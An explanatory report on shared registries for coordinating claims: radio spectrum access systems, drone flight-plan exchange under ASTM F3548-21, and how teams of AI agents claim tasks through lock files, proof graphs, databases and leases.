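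Administrators can also approve grants during the day without consulting each other, because the nightly calculation reserves a small part of each interference limit and divides it among them. If the limit is 12 units, for example, the calculation might distribute 11.4 and leave three administrators 0.2 each to hand out. Even if all three use their full share, the total cannot exceed 12. A radio that needs more than its administrator has left can get a grant, but it cannot transmit until the next night's calculation gives it a share.

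With this design, the pooled record can be a day out of date, so a radio that obtains grants from two administrators in the morning may keep both until the following night. This delay is tolerable for equipment fixed to a tower, but AI agents often make claims that last minutes, and a registry that detected a double booking the next day would be of little use to them. Dividing a reserve in advance would work better for agents. Several registries could each hold part of a compute budget and make grants without checking with the others each time.

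Administrators may be able to pool less data. *Independent Calculation of Move Lists for Incumbent Protection*, by Souryal and Nguyen at NIST, proposes that each administrator manage its own radios separately, using a statistical upper bound on the interference that all the radios could cause together. The administrators would no longer need complete information about everyone's radios. But such a method may suspend more radios than necessary, because a bound has to allow for cases that a full calculation could rule out.

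### A simpler registry at 6 GHz

Automated frequency coordination systems do a similar job for the more powerful Wi-Fi transmitters in the 6 GHz band. A transmitter sends its location and gets back a list of channels and power limits, much as in a spectrum inquiry. It mostly has to avoid fixed microwave links, whose positions are already on file, so the systems need no radar sensors and the transmitter has to check in only about once a day. The systems also don't have to divide an interference limit among the Wi-Fi users, so they have no equivalent of the 12-unit calculation.

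In January 2026, the FCC issued an order creating another kind of 6 GHz device, called "geofenced variable power" devices, which NAPCO's *FCC Issues Fourth Report and Order and Third Further Notice* (2026) describes. They may operate outdoors and at higher power than the existing low-power devices, subject to restrictions on where they transmit. A map of forbidden places can do much of what a registry does when the things it protects stay in place, but ships move, and so do most of the files and servers that agents share.

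### How well does it work?

The 3.5 GHz systems can serve several hundred thousand radios. In *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data from April 2021 to July 2024*, Boulware and Romaniello (2024) used the administrators' records and found that the number of active devices rose by 270,621 to 400,403, about three times the starting figure. They wrote for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the US government's use of radio. According to NTIA's *Summary and Acknowledgements* for the same report, 82.7% of counties had at least one active device.

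Growth has slowed considerably since then. The number of devices rose by nearly 96,000 in 2022 and about 78,000 in 2023, according to *Rural CBRS sites have more than doubled since 2021, NTIA report says* (RCR Wireless News, 2024). The Wireless Innovation Forum (2025) counted 401,257 devices across all administrators in March 2025, barely more than there had been eight months earlier. In June 2026, *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) reported more than 442,000, a figure from a study that supporters of the band had commissioned. If the counts are comparable, the band has gained about 42,000 devices in two years.

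If each of 442,000 radios held one grant and sent a heartbeat every 60 seconds, the systems would together receive about 7,400 heartbeats a second, or about 250 if the interval were 30 minutes. Federated Wireless would receive most of them, since by Neenan's account it now handles 83% of the devices. Google is closing its system in 2027. If a system became overloaded, radios that got no reply to their heartbeats would eventually have to stop transmitting. *A Study of Timing Constraints and SAS Overload of SAS-CBSD Protocol* examines how heartbeats and grant requests fail when one system serves too many radios.

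There is less public evidence about whether the radars have been free of interference. A federal measurement programme run by NASCTN, a network of government test centres, has more than 20 sensor-years of data on signals in the band. Its 2026 presentation covers how to record and classify those signals, which is a step towards measuring harm but doesn't show how often any occurs. The secrecy that protects the ships also makes outside checks difficult, because the systems may not keep a history of radar movements to compare with the radios' transmissions. The big carriers, who want to change the rules, mainly complain about low power and underuse, which counts slightly in the design's favour.

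Under the rules, general users have "no expectation of interference protection" from one another, and they must accept interference from both upper tiers. Two neighbouring businesses can hold valid grants for the same channel, follow every instruction and still disrupt each other's signals. Higher-power general users must cooperate in choosing frequencies, and Google's system suggests channels that would reduce interference, but it is not required to keep neighbours on separate channels.

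Almost all radios in the band are in this position. Neenan (2026), in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*, reports that 96.3% used the general tier as of July 2026, based on an analysis of one administrator's data. The system thus strictly protects higher tiers from lower ones but regulates the majority fairly loosely. A registry for AI agents that copied it would keep ordinary agents away from critical systems, but it would need another rule to stop them from overwriting each other's work.

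### The dispute over power and auctions

The large mobile carriers dislike the arrangement. They argue that the low power limits make the licences less useful for mobile coverage and leave valuable frequencies underused. Verizon, which spent nearly $2 billion on priority licences in 2020, has proposed a new category of transmitter with much higher power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). AT&T also supports higher power, and has suggested moving the present users to other frequencies and auctioning the band to carriers.

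Since 2024, the FCC has been considering the band's technical rules, including whether to allow higher power, in a proceeding called *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band*. A July 2025 budget law then ordered auctions of 800 MHz of spectrum and did not exempt this band.

Rural internet providers, cable companies and manufacturers with private networks want to keep the rules as they are. Two senators from different parties, Lujan and Fischer (2026), also want this, and wrote to the FCC that changes could raise the risk of interference and "squeeze out" existing users. Many of those users chose equipment and planned networks assuming their neighbours would stay within the present limits.

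Andy Clegg, a former Google engineer who helped create the framework, has given two reasons for concern about higher transmitter power. The first is that it would displace more general users, because the system draws a licensee's contour where the signal fades to a set level, and raising the power pushes that contour outwards. In open country, ten times the power would reach roughly three times as far and cover ten times the area, though hills and buildings reduce the effect. The second is that stronger transmitters would have to stop over a wider area when a radar appeared.

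Clegg's other reason is that the systems manage interference only between radios on the same channel, but a powerful transmitter can also disturb radios on the adjacent channel. "The spectrum access systems have no way of dealing with this," Clegg told a meeting in May 2026. In such a case, each radio would have a valid grant and the record would show no conflict.

Clegg has done paid work for a group that opposes higher power, but readers can check both of these objections against the rules. The forecasts of damage are harder to assess. The Washington Examiner's *Don't let big carriers wreck America's most innovative spectrum band*, an opinion article, warns of a 1,000-fold loss of data capacity at factories and repeated broadband outages in rural communities. Such effects would depend on the number and location of the stronger transmitters.

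The two sides also disagree about how to measure use. Lujan and Fischer compared more than 422,000 devices in the band with nearly 250,000 large cellular sites nationwide. This comparison favors the band, because a device may be a 1-watt unit inside a warehouse. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Advisor Wants More Study on CBRS Usage* (2026) reports that Arpan Sura, an adviser to the FCC's chairman, questioned whether device counts were a good indicator. Tom Power, formerly general counsel of the wireless industry's trade group, suggested drive tests to measure how much of the capacity people use. Those tests would address the carriers' criticism more directly, but measuring traffic alone could undervalue a rural network that serves a few homes with no other connection.

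An auction does not appear imminent. Power said in February 2026 that AT&T's plan had little momentum, and that current users would need compensation for moving or permission to stay under the existing rules. *FCC Adviser Says More Spectrum Auction NPRMs Coming Soon* (Keith, 2026) reports that in September Sura named three bands the FCC hoped to auction in 2027, and the 3.5 GHz band was not among them. The proposal to raise transmission power is the more immediate risk for general users, because it could reduce the spectrum available to them without revoking any grants.

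## How do rival drone operators share airspace without a controller?

Drone delivery companies share airspace by checking one another's flight plans before take-off. Each operator uses a service supplier, whose software plans the operator's flights and compares them with everyone else's. The suppliers may be rivals, but they exchange records under common rules and so form a federated registry, as the spectrum access systems do. Unlike those systems, they can't leave the comparison until night, because a drone may take off minutes after a customer places an order. According to the US government's ICAO paper *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States*, the system complements air traffic control and does not replace it.

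ASTM International, a standards body, publishes the common rules in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548-21. National regulators decide whether to make the standard compulsory.

### Plans made of volumes

An operational intent is a flight plan expressed as one or more volumes of airspace, each with a start and an end time. The plan for a drone carrying lunch from a restaurant to a house might be a column above the restaurant from 12:00 to 12:02, a corridor along the route from 12:01 to 12:06, and a column above the house from 12:05 to 12:08. The times overlap because each volume starts at the earliest moment the drone could enter it and ends at the latest moment it could leave.

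Two plans conflict if a volume from one shares any point with a volume from the other and their times overlap. Another drone could therefore use the same corridor at 12:10, or pass underneath it at 12:03.

The width of the corridor depends on how accurately the drone flies. The supplier allows for errors in the drawn route, the drone's steering and its position estimate, and adds time for wind or a late departure. Operators with better navigation can claim narrower corridors and fit more flights into the same airspace. Only the drone's own supplier needs to know these details. If suppliers exchanged plain routes instead, each would need to know how every rival's aircraft performed, and ASTM International expects that some would just assume the performance of the least capable drone. AI agents with different owners could likewise claim the files they might touch, and for how long, without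 explaining their tasks to a competitor.

### The exchange, step by step

All the suppliers in a region share one small index, the Discovery and Synchronization Service. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, a NASA memorandum (Rios, 2024), describes an index that divides the map into a grid of cells and lists the flights planned in each cell and how to contact their suppliers. The suppliers keep the detailed plans. InterUSS, the open-source project that publishes the index software, says this protects the privacy of operators and consumers.

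A supplier that wants to add a flight goes through these steps:

1. It draws the volumes for the flight.
2. It asks the index which other plans are in or near that airspace. The index returns a list, with an address for each plan's supplier.
3. It contacts those suppliers and fetches each plan's volumes, its priority and its version code, a string that changes whenever the plan changes.
4. It compares the volumes. If it finds a conflict that the regulator doesn't allow, it changes the route or the time and compares again.
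5. It submits the new plan's outline to the index, together with the version codes of all the plans it has consulted.
6. The index looks up which plans are now in those cells. If the submission includes a current code for each, the index records the new plan and gives it a code of its own. If any code is missing or out of date, the index refuses.
7. The supplier sends the details of its plan to any other supplier that has asked for news of the area.

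The supplier has to submit the codes again just before take-off, when it changes the plan's state from accepted to activated.

The index checks only that the supplier has the latest version of every nearby plan. It doesn't compare the volumes themselves, so it relies on the supplier to have avoided conflicts. In Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow* (2020), the co-chair of the group that wrote the standard explains that a supplier planning a flight must show that it knows about every other flight planned nearby. A supplier with faulty software could submit the right codes with a plan that crossed another supplier's. The other supplier would receive the details and could notice the conflict, but only after the plan was on record.

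This makes the suppliers' software as important as the index, and participants test it before they let a newcomer in. Clark (2024) describes suppliers around Dallas working through a shared set of automated tests, a form of "industry self-governance". The index is also tested. In one check that InterUSS publishes, the test program records a plan, then submits an overlapping one without the first plan's code. The index passes if it refuses the second plan and returns a list of the plans that conflict with it.

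### Two planners at once

The version codes matter most when two suppliers plan at the same time. Suppose suppliers P and Q each want to send a drone over the same street at 12:03, and another plan, K, already exists nearby.

At 11:50:00, both suppliers query the index, which lists only K. Both fetch K and its code, K1, from its owner and find that K isn't in their way. At 11:50:02, P submits its plan with K1. The index has no other plan in those cells, so it accepts P's plan and gives it the code P1. At 11:50:03, Q submits its plan, also with K1. There are now two plans in those cells, and Q has supplied the code for only one of them, so the index rejects Q's plan and notifies Q of P's. Q fetches P's plan, sees that the flights cross, delays its own by ten minutes, and submits again with K1 and P1. The index accepts the revised plan.

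Without the codes, the index would have recorded both plans, even though each supplier had honestly checked and found the street free. As in any registry, the test and the recording must be one indivisible step. An early description of the project by InterUSS confirms that the method is a form of check at commit. A refusal does little harm here because the drones are still on the ground and the supplier loses only a few seconds of planning.

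Several organisations each host a copy of the index. Rios says the industry wanted the system to survive the failure of any one host, and didn't want to have to "pick a winner" to run it. But the copies have to agree at every moment. If P used one copy and Q used another that had not yet received P's plan, Q's submission would pass. The hosts therefore run their machines as a single database that prioritises consistency, which can make it slower and less available during a fault. Rios is more worried about two separate indexes that have to work together, and compares them to prisoners in different cells who play chess by calling out their moves, each keeping track on a separate board.

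The grid makes the index fast but causes some needless refusals. Because the cells are coarser than the volumes, the index never misses a real overlap, but a supplier sometimes has to provide the code of a plan that is merely close by. Refusals increase with traffic. Suppose a supplier takes two seconds between reading the plans and submitting its own, and a nearby plan appears or changes once every 140 seconds. The chance that the supplier's codes go out of date before it submits is 1 − e^(−2/140), or about 1.4%. With a hundred times as much traffic in the same cells, the chance would be about 76%, and the supplier would need four attempts on average. Only local traffic counts, so a busy suburb doesn't slow planning on the other side of the city.

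### Who gives way

Under F3548-21, the regulator sets priority levels and decides whether flight plans of equal priority may conflict. A supplier must plan around any flight of higher priority. One regulator might let hobby flights of equal priority overlap and rely on the pilots to watch each other's drones, while another might forbid it. Where such conflicts are forbidden, the plan recorded first takes precedence.

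The US scheme introduced two priority levels for flight plans in 2026. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft document from the drone company DroneUp, says the company had to support them by 6 March. A high-priority plan is allowed to conflict with a low-priority one, even if the low-priority drone is already in the air. The suppliers then have to notify the people or software in charge of the flights. An operator must submit a justification to a committee that oversees the shared airspace before using the high level.

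The committee partly protects against an operator that calls every parcel urgent, but it judges the operator's case in advance, so an approved operator could still overstate the urgency of a particular flight. Regular reports on the use of the high priority level would help reveal this. According to Lamprecht, participants had asked for a way to track the effects of high-priority flights, but the monthly report had no updated template for it. HSToday's *The Airspace Challenge Facing America's Public Safety Drone Programs* reports that priority between public safety drones and commercial deliveries has had only limited testing.

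Most deliveries have equal priority, so the first-come rule matters more to the companies. It favours operators that know their schedules early. A pharmacy with a regular noon flight can book its corridor in the morning, while a restaurant can't book until a customer orders. If filing is free, operators also have a reason to claim more airspace than they need, or to file plans for flights they may never make.

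The standard calls for volumes no larger than safety requires. It sets no requirements for fair access, but it does require suppliers to keep logs to inform later rules. In the Wing interview, Glasgow defended leaving out fairness requirements, arguing that nobody yet had enough data. Glasgow said experience with airliners would not carry over to drones, because airliners share the same airports and routes. Glasgow expected a later version to let one supplier ask another to move a flight, and thought companies would often agree because the alternative might be "a very heavy-handed approach" from outside. That seems plausible when a few companies deal with each other every day, but less so for thousands of AI agents that may never deal with each other again. A regulator could also charge for airspace, for example through auctions.

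### When a drone leaves its volume

A plan is useful to others only if the drone follows it, so suppliers also monitor flights. They usually compare the position the drone reports with the volumes of airspace in its plan, and treat a long gap in reports as a departure from the plan. If a drone works where its signals can't get out, such as inside a pipe or under a bridge, the regulator may allow the operator to report by other means, including a person watching the drone.

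| State of the plan | What it means | Version codes needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The index has recorded the plan, and the drone has not started | Yes |
| Activated | The operator is using the planned airspace | Yes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes or times but may return | No |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow its plan | No |
| Ended | The supplier deletes the plan | No |

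If wind pushes a drone out of its corridor, its supplier marks its plan as nonconforming and adds an extra volume of airspace covering where the drone may now go. This volume may overlap other plans, but the index accepts it without version codes because the drone is already there and refusing to record it would hide the danger. Suppliers with flights nearby receive a notice and can ask for the drone's position. They have to plan new flights around the extra volume, while operators already in its path decide for themselves whether to turn, land or carry on.

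If the drone returns to its corridor, its supplier removes the extra volume and the flight continues as planned. If the drone stays out too long, the plan becomes contingent and can't return to normal. The supplier then replaces the original volumes with an estimate of where the drone might travel. This may be a short path to a landing place or, if the operator has lost control, everywhere the drone can still reach.

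Suppliers also track how often each operator's drones leave their volumes across many flights. Frequent departures may mean that the operator draws its volumes too small or misjudges what its aircraft can do, so this tracking discourages operators from claiming too little airspace. It can't detect volumes that are too large, because a drone in an oversized volume always appears compliant. Operators can therefore claim more airspace than they need without being flagged by this check.

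The registry also cannot physically stop a drone whose plan it has refused from taking off, whereas a radio in the 3.5 GHz band has to stop transmitting when its permission expires. The registry can only refuse to record the plan and leave enforcement to the regulator.

### What the safety analysis leaves out

ASTM International estimates that planning ahead in this way makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray from their plans.

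Shared plans can prevent a collision only if both drones take part. If drones meet at random and 90% of them take part, both do so in 81% of encounters. Shared plans can't help in the other 19%, so collisions fall to about a fifth at best. A hundredfold reduction would require about 99.5% of drones to take part, even if none ever strayed from its plan. A registry for AI agents would have the same problem with any resource that agents could use without consulting it.

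The analysis covers only collisions between participating drones. It excludes helicopters and other crewed aircraft unless someone has entered their flights as a constraint, which is a marked volume of airspace such as an air ambulance's landing zone. The supplier only has to pass on this information, and the drone's operator is responsible for obeying any restriction. The standard also doesn't cover manoeuvres to avoid a collision in flight, or places without a lasting internet connection. ASTM International says the analysis is not a full safety case for any particular operator.

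Sometimes a supplier will also find no free route. The standard deliberately specifies how to detect conflicts but not how to resolve them, so that suppliers can compete to find better methods. A drone that hasn't taken off may have to stay on the ground, but operators whose drones are already in the air need some other way to avoid each other.

### The Dallas operations

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested parts of the standard with six suppliers between July 2022 and April 2023. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* says that giving operators more information about nearby flights helped them plan and replan. Commercial use followed, and after a year the national scheme had 13 participants and supported flights in five states, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace.

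The best-known flights are in the suburbs of Dallas, where Flytrex delivers food and a competitor, Wing, flies from nearby sites. In June 2026 Flytrex announced that it had reached nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators. The figure is the company's own and comes from the headline of a press release, which sUAS News published as *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). The text gives a smaller number for January and February, when Flytrex and Wing together made about 8,000 deliveries in two areas that both serve.

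Both figures may be right. Flytrex says daily flights rose 215% from January to February. If the companies flew on about as many days in each month, February had roughly 6,100 of the 8,000 flights, and growth to 10,000 a month by June is plausible. But "overlapping" seems to describe the service areas, and the release doesn't give the number of these flights that would have come near each other without the exchange.

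Flytrex also reports that the system deconflicted every plan, with "zero airspace conflicts". The exchange is built to prevent conflicting plans from being recorded, so this mostly shows that the software worked as intended. Figures on how often companies had to delay or reroute flights, and how often drones left their volumes, would be more informative, but the release gives neither.

The traffic is also light for a registry. About 8,000 flights over 31 active days is roughly 258 a day. If the two areas had equal shares, each saw a flight roughly every five minutes over a ten-hour day. sUAS News reports 17 participants in January 2026, counting both suppliers and operators. Dallas shows that commercial rivals can run such a registry every day without a controller, but it doesn't test the index with nearly as many claims as a large population of AI agents would make.

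### Planning ahead or avoiding in flight

Companies disagree about how much they can rely on planning flights in advance as traffic grows. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter differed over strategic deconfliction, which means arranging flights in advance so that they don't meet, and dynamic deconfliction, which means adjusting them in the air.

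Planning ahead suits deliveries, because the operator knows the route before take-off and can easily change it. It can also keep drones apart when they have no means of detecting each other. But it depends on everyone filing a plan and being able to keep to it, both of which are hard for a helicopter pilot searching for a missing person.

Avoidance in flight can deal with aircraft that never filed a plan, if at least one of the two aircraft detects the other in time. A speaker in *Solving the BVLOS Challenge*, an article from the helicopter trade group Vertical Aviation International, argues that US airspace is safe only if every aircraft has the same duty to detect and avoid all the others. The article mentions a drone that hit a Robinson R44 helicopter at 180 feet over Daytona, Florida. A registry of drone plans would probably not have prevented that collision unless the drone's operator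 had filed a plan and the helicopter pilot had known about it.

Commercial UAV News describes the FAA's model for low-altitude airspace as having a layer for each method. Planning before flight removes most conflicts, and coordination in flight handles the relatively few changes that come up afterwards. It is harder to decide who must give way when a drone with a plan meets an aircraft without one.

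### The unfinished US rule

The FAA addresses this question in its proposed Part 108 rule, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) gives the timetable. Congress asked for a proposal by September 2024, and the FAA published one on 7 August 2025. By law, the final rule was due 16 months later, on 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final text on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December.

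Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to yield to a drone. Exceptions would apply near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. The change would pressure pilots to broadcast their positions, which would help any system that depends on knowing who is in the air.

Pilots' groups object that the change would shift the burden onto people who used the airspace first. AOPA, which represents private pilots, opposed it in its response to the FAA and included concerns from groups representing firefighting and air ambulance pilots, balloonists and parachutists. Current rules give priority to the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and a balloon can hardly steer out of a drone's way. The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January 2026. According to Ryan, a later report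 from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

### The European design

The European Union settled its rules earlier, and its regulation on U-space, the European name for drone traffic management, has applied since January 2023. Its technical structure is similar to the American one, with competing suppliers that exchange flight plans. InterUSS designs its index software to meet both the U-space rules and the ASTM standard.

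The European and US systems differ mainly in where the duty to take part comes from. In Europe, once a government designates an area as U-space airspace, drone operators there must use a certified supplier and obtain an authorisation for each flight. Suppliers process requests of equal priority in order of arrival, so operators who plan early have the same advantage as in Texas. In the US, companies built the exchange among themselves under an FAA evaluation, and a new supplier joins by signing a data-sharing and governance agreement.

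The European rules also differ on crewed aircraft, which must continuously broadcast their positions in U-space airspace without air traffic control so that suppliers can warn nearby drones. The American proposal would let pilots fly without broadcasting in many places, but they would lose the right of way. In principle, the European approach gives suppliers a more complete record of traffic, which is important because the safety benefit shrinks quickly when some aircraft are missing. But it applies only in airspace a government has designated, while the American exchange can expand wherever two participating companies start to fly over the same streets.

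## Which registry designs coordinate AI agents today, and how far do they scale?

Teams of AI agents mostly coordinate through tools programmers already had, such as a folder of small files, a graph of tasks or a table in a database. Anthropic has used a database to coordinate 1,000 agents working on one project at once, but it owned all of them. Designs for agents with different owners are newer, and their developers have tested them with only a few agents.

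### Sixteen agents and a folder

In February 2026, a team of 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and sent finished changes to a main copy in Git. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the simple registry that kept the agents from picking the same job. For example, an agent claimed the work on if-statements by putting a file named "parse_if_statement.txt" in a folder of current tasks. It then did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, sent the result to the main copy and deleted the file.

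When agents tried to claim the same task, Git resolved the conflict by accepting a change only if it built on the newest version of the main copy. Suppose agents A and B both add the if-statement file and A's arrives first. Git rejects B's submission because the main copy has changed. B downloads the new version, finds A's file and has to choose another task. Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin use an even simpler way to make a claim, a command that creates a folder and fails if the folder already exists.

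The lock files covered tasks but not the code each task would change, so merge conflicts were frequent. Carlini found that the agents could usually resolve them without help. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 140 million tokens for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a working version of Linux.

The method stopped working when the agents first tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then they had hundreds of separate failing tests, and each agent could take a different one. Compiling the kernel was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. A lock on that bug would have prevented the overwriting but left 15 agents with nothing to do.

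Carlini divided the task with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler. This let agents look for different bugs in different files, although some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled both files in a particular pair.

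### Dozens of agents and a graph

A folder of lock files shows which tasks other agents have taken, but not which tasks are ready to start or how they fit together. Agents needed that information to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

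According to Anthropic, the agents' early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and those attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof's lines. *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that the agents also duplicated work. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia.

The platform's basic entry is a statement, meaning one theorem that needs a proof. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent with a hard statement T can publish three easier ones, L1, L2 and L3, and a short proof that T follows from them. Lean checks that proof immediately, before anyone has proved L1, L2 or L3. Other agents work on those three or split them further. Once all three have proofs, the platform marks T as proved. The links between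 statements form a graph, and an agent looking for work can ask which unproved statements are ready.

This design removes most of the need for locks. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite each other. If two agents prove the same statement, the platform can keep both proofs, and the only loss is the tokens spent on the second.

Editing shared files would be much slower. When an agent changes a lemma in Lean, the computer has to recompile everything that depends on it. Large teams that keep their proofs in Git therefore put changes through a single merge queue, which Chen and colleagues report became the bottleneck. One such project used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines of Lean in a week. Six agents on Prove2Me wrote 151,000 lines on a different textbook in 13 days, using two people's subscriptions for about $400 in total.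 The smaller team had newer models, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the platform.

Two agents may still write the same lemma in incompatible forms, and then neither can use the other's work. Prove2Me therefore lets the person who starts a project set the wording of its main lemmas, and it instructs agents to search for an existing statement before adding a new one.

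A false statement does more damage, because other agents may spend days building on it. In one project, an agent disproved a lemma that another agent's proof relied on, and the second agent published a corrected version. During the Fermat project, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that these checks caught several false statements early.

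### A thousand agents and a database

In November 2026, Anthropic repeated the Fermat project without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that shared a Git repository and a SQL database, a set of tables that programs read and change with short commands. Anthropic prompted the lead to split the problem and assign the parts. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

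| | First project | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph | SQL database and Git |
| Starting material | The theorem and public libraries of proofs | 60 statements, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions about priorities | None, apart from automatic reminders of the time left |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
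| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The rerun shows that 1,000 agents can organise a large project with general-purpose tools. It was about nine times as fast as the first run and used a third of the tokens, but it also had a newer model, a list of milestones and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't show that a database works better than a graph.

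Hardware became a limit long before the registry did. When Anthropic ran whole teams of agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs with 100 agents because they ran out of memory, disk space or processor capacity. It then gave each agent a small virtual machine.

The coding company Cursor hit a similar limit at several hundred agents. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that after Cursor restricted each agent's memory, the disk of its large shared machine became the bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling the same project at once. The number of agents a machine can support therefore depends heavily on what they are doing.

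Claims put little strain on a database. If each of 1,000 agents claimed a new task every ten minutes, the database would receive fewer than two claims a second. Anthropic used Postgres, a common database program that can handle far more than that. Martin's reasons for choosing SQL are that it suits many ways of organising information, it copes with simultaneous writes, and Claude can already use it.

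Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that agents sharing notes can get stuck answering each other's entries, using up tokens without making progress. Locks don't prevent this, so the guide recommends a time limit or an agent assigned to decide when to stop.

### Claiming a task in one step

Like any registry, the database has to test and record a claim in one indivisible step. Suppose it has a row for each task, with a space for the owner's name, and agents A and B both want task 17:

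1. Each agent sends one command: make me the owner of task 17 if it has no owner.
2. A's command arrives first. The database locks the row, finds no owner and writes A's name.
3. B's command waits a few milliseconds until A's change is final.
4. The database tests B's condition against the updated row. The task now has an owner, so nothing changes.
5. The database tells each agent how many rows its command changed. A gets the answer 1 and starts work. B gets 0 and looks for another task.

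The database locks the row only while it records the claim, but the claim can last for hours. Other agents can keep using the rest of the table in the meantime.

If 1,000 agents ask for the next free task at once, their commands queue for the same row. Postgres can avoid this by skipping any row that another command has locked, so each agent gets a different task without waiting.

### When the holder stalls

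A lock file has no end time. In the compiler project, one agent accidentally shut down the program that was running it, and any lock it held at that moment would have stayed in the folder until somebody removed it. Leases avoid this by expiring. A number on each lease, like the one in the sequencers of Google's Chubby, then stops a stalled agent that wakes up from overwriting its successor's work:

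- At 10:00, A claims task 17. The database gives it a ten-minute lease with the number 33.
- At 10:04, A's virtual machine freezes, and A doesn't renew the lease.
- At 10:11, B finds that the lease has expired and claims the task. The database raises the number to 34.
- At 10:25, B records its result under number 34.
- At 10:30, A's machine recovers. A has no sign that any time has passed, and it submits its own result under number 33.
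- The database compares 33 with the current number, 34, and rejects A's result.

The number helps only if the system that stores the result checks it. Suppose A asks the database whether its lease is still valid, gets a yes, and then freezes before sending its code to Git. That answer was correct when given but may be half an hour old when the code arrives, so the Git server has to check the number itself as it accepts the code.

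MPAC, the protocol from Qian and colleagues for agents with different owners, applies a similar rule to messages. An agent gets a new session number when it reconnects, and the coordinator raises its own number whenever it restarts. These numbers let the coordinator reject messages from before the interruption. If an agent stops sending heartbeats, the coordinator suspends its work, and another agent may take over with approval. Qian and colleagues tested this with three agents, making one unresponsive.

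A short lease might expire while a healthy agent is still thinking, so a program usually renews it for the agent. But a renewal shows only that the program is running. Carlini found that Claude has no sense of time and will "happily spend hours running tests", so a registry also needs to limit how many times an agent can renew without making progress.

### Waiting or starting again

Cursor tried both locking and check at commit with the same kind of team. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes 20 agents of equal rank that coordinated through one shared file with a lock. The team slowed to the output of two or three agents because the rest were waiting for the lock. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, tried to take it again while holding it, or edited the file without it.

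Much of that waiting was avoidable, because the lock covered the whole record and the agents decided when to release it. In the database example, software locks a single row and releases it milliseconds later.

Cursor then switched to check at commit. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames the lack of a hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard parts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the agents needed a lead than that either method is better.

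Check at commit wastes more work when tasks are long. An agent that works for T minutes needs e^(T/S) attempts on average if other agents change something it relies on every S minutes. The arithmetic is the same as for the drone suppliers' version codes. A ten-minute task takes about 1.6 attempts with a relevant change every 20 minutes, but 148 with one every two minutes. Each failed attempt can waste minutes of paid reasoning.

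Chroma, a database company, designed a system to save that reasoning. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes agents that maintain a shared wiki. Each agent takes a batch of new information, searches for relevant pages and updates them, which can take several minutes. It can't reserve all the pages beforehand because it only learns which ones it needs as it works.

The design, which Chroma calls Fission, gives an agent an exclusive lock on each page when the agent first reads it. If an agent needs a page that another agent holds, the one with the older batch has priority. Suppose agent B has rewritten the payroll page and is now working on the benefits page. Agent A has an older batch and needs the benefits page, so it takes the lock from B. If B had needed a page that A held, B would have waited. Because only the agent with the newer batch ever waits, two agents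 can never wait for each other.

Fission keeps B's payroll edit, whereas a conventional database that used this rule would also undo the edit, because it treats all of B's changes as one unit. B gives up its locks and tries its batch again later. It keeps its place in the order of age, so eventually it becomes the oldest and no other agent can interrupt it. B loses only the reasoning it hadn't yet written to a page.

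In exchange, readers may find a batch half applied, with payroll updated but not benefits. Escriva accepts this because a correct edit to one wiki page is still useful without the others. The same approach would be riskier in software, where an agent that renames a function has to change every file that uses it. Chroma sells the product that uses Fission, so its claims about how much work the design saves need independent testing.

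### How conflicts grow with the team

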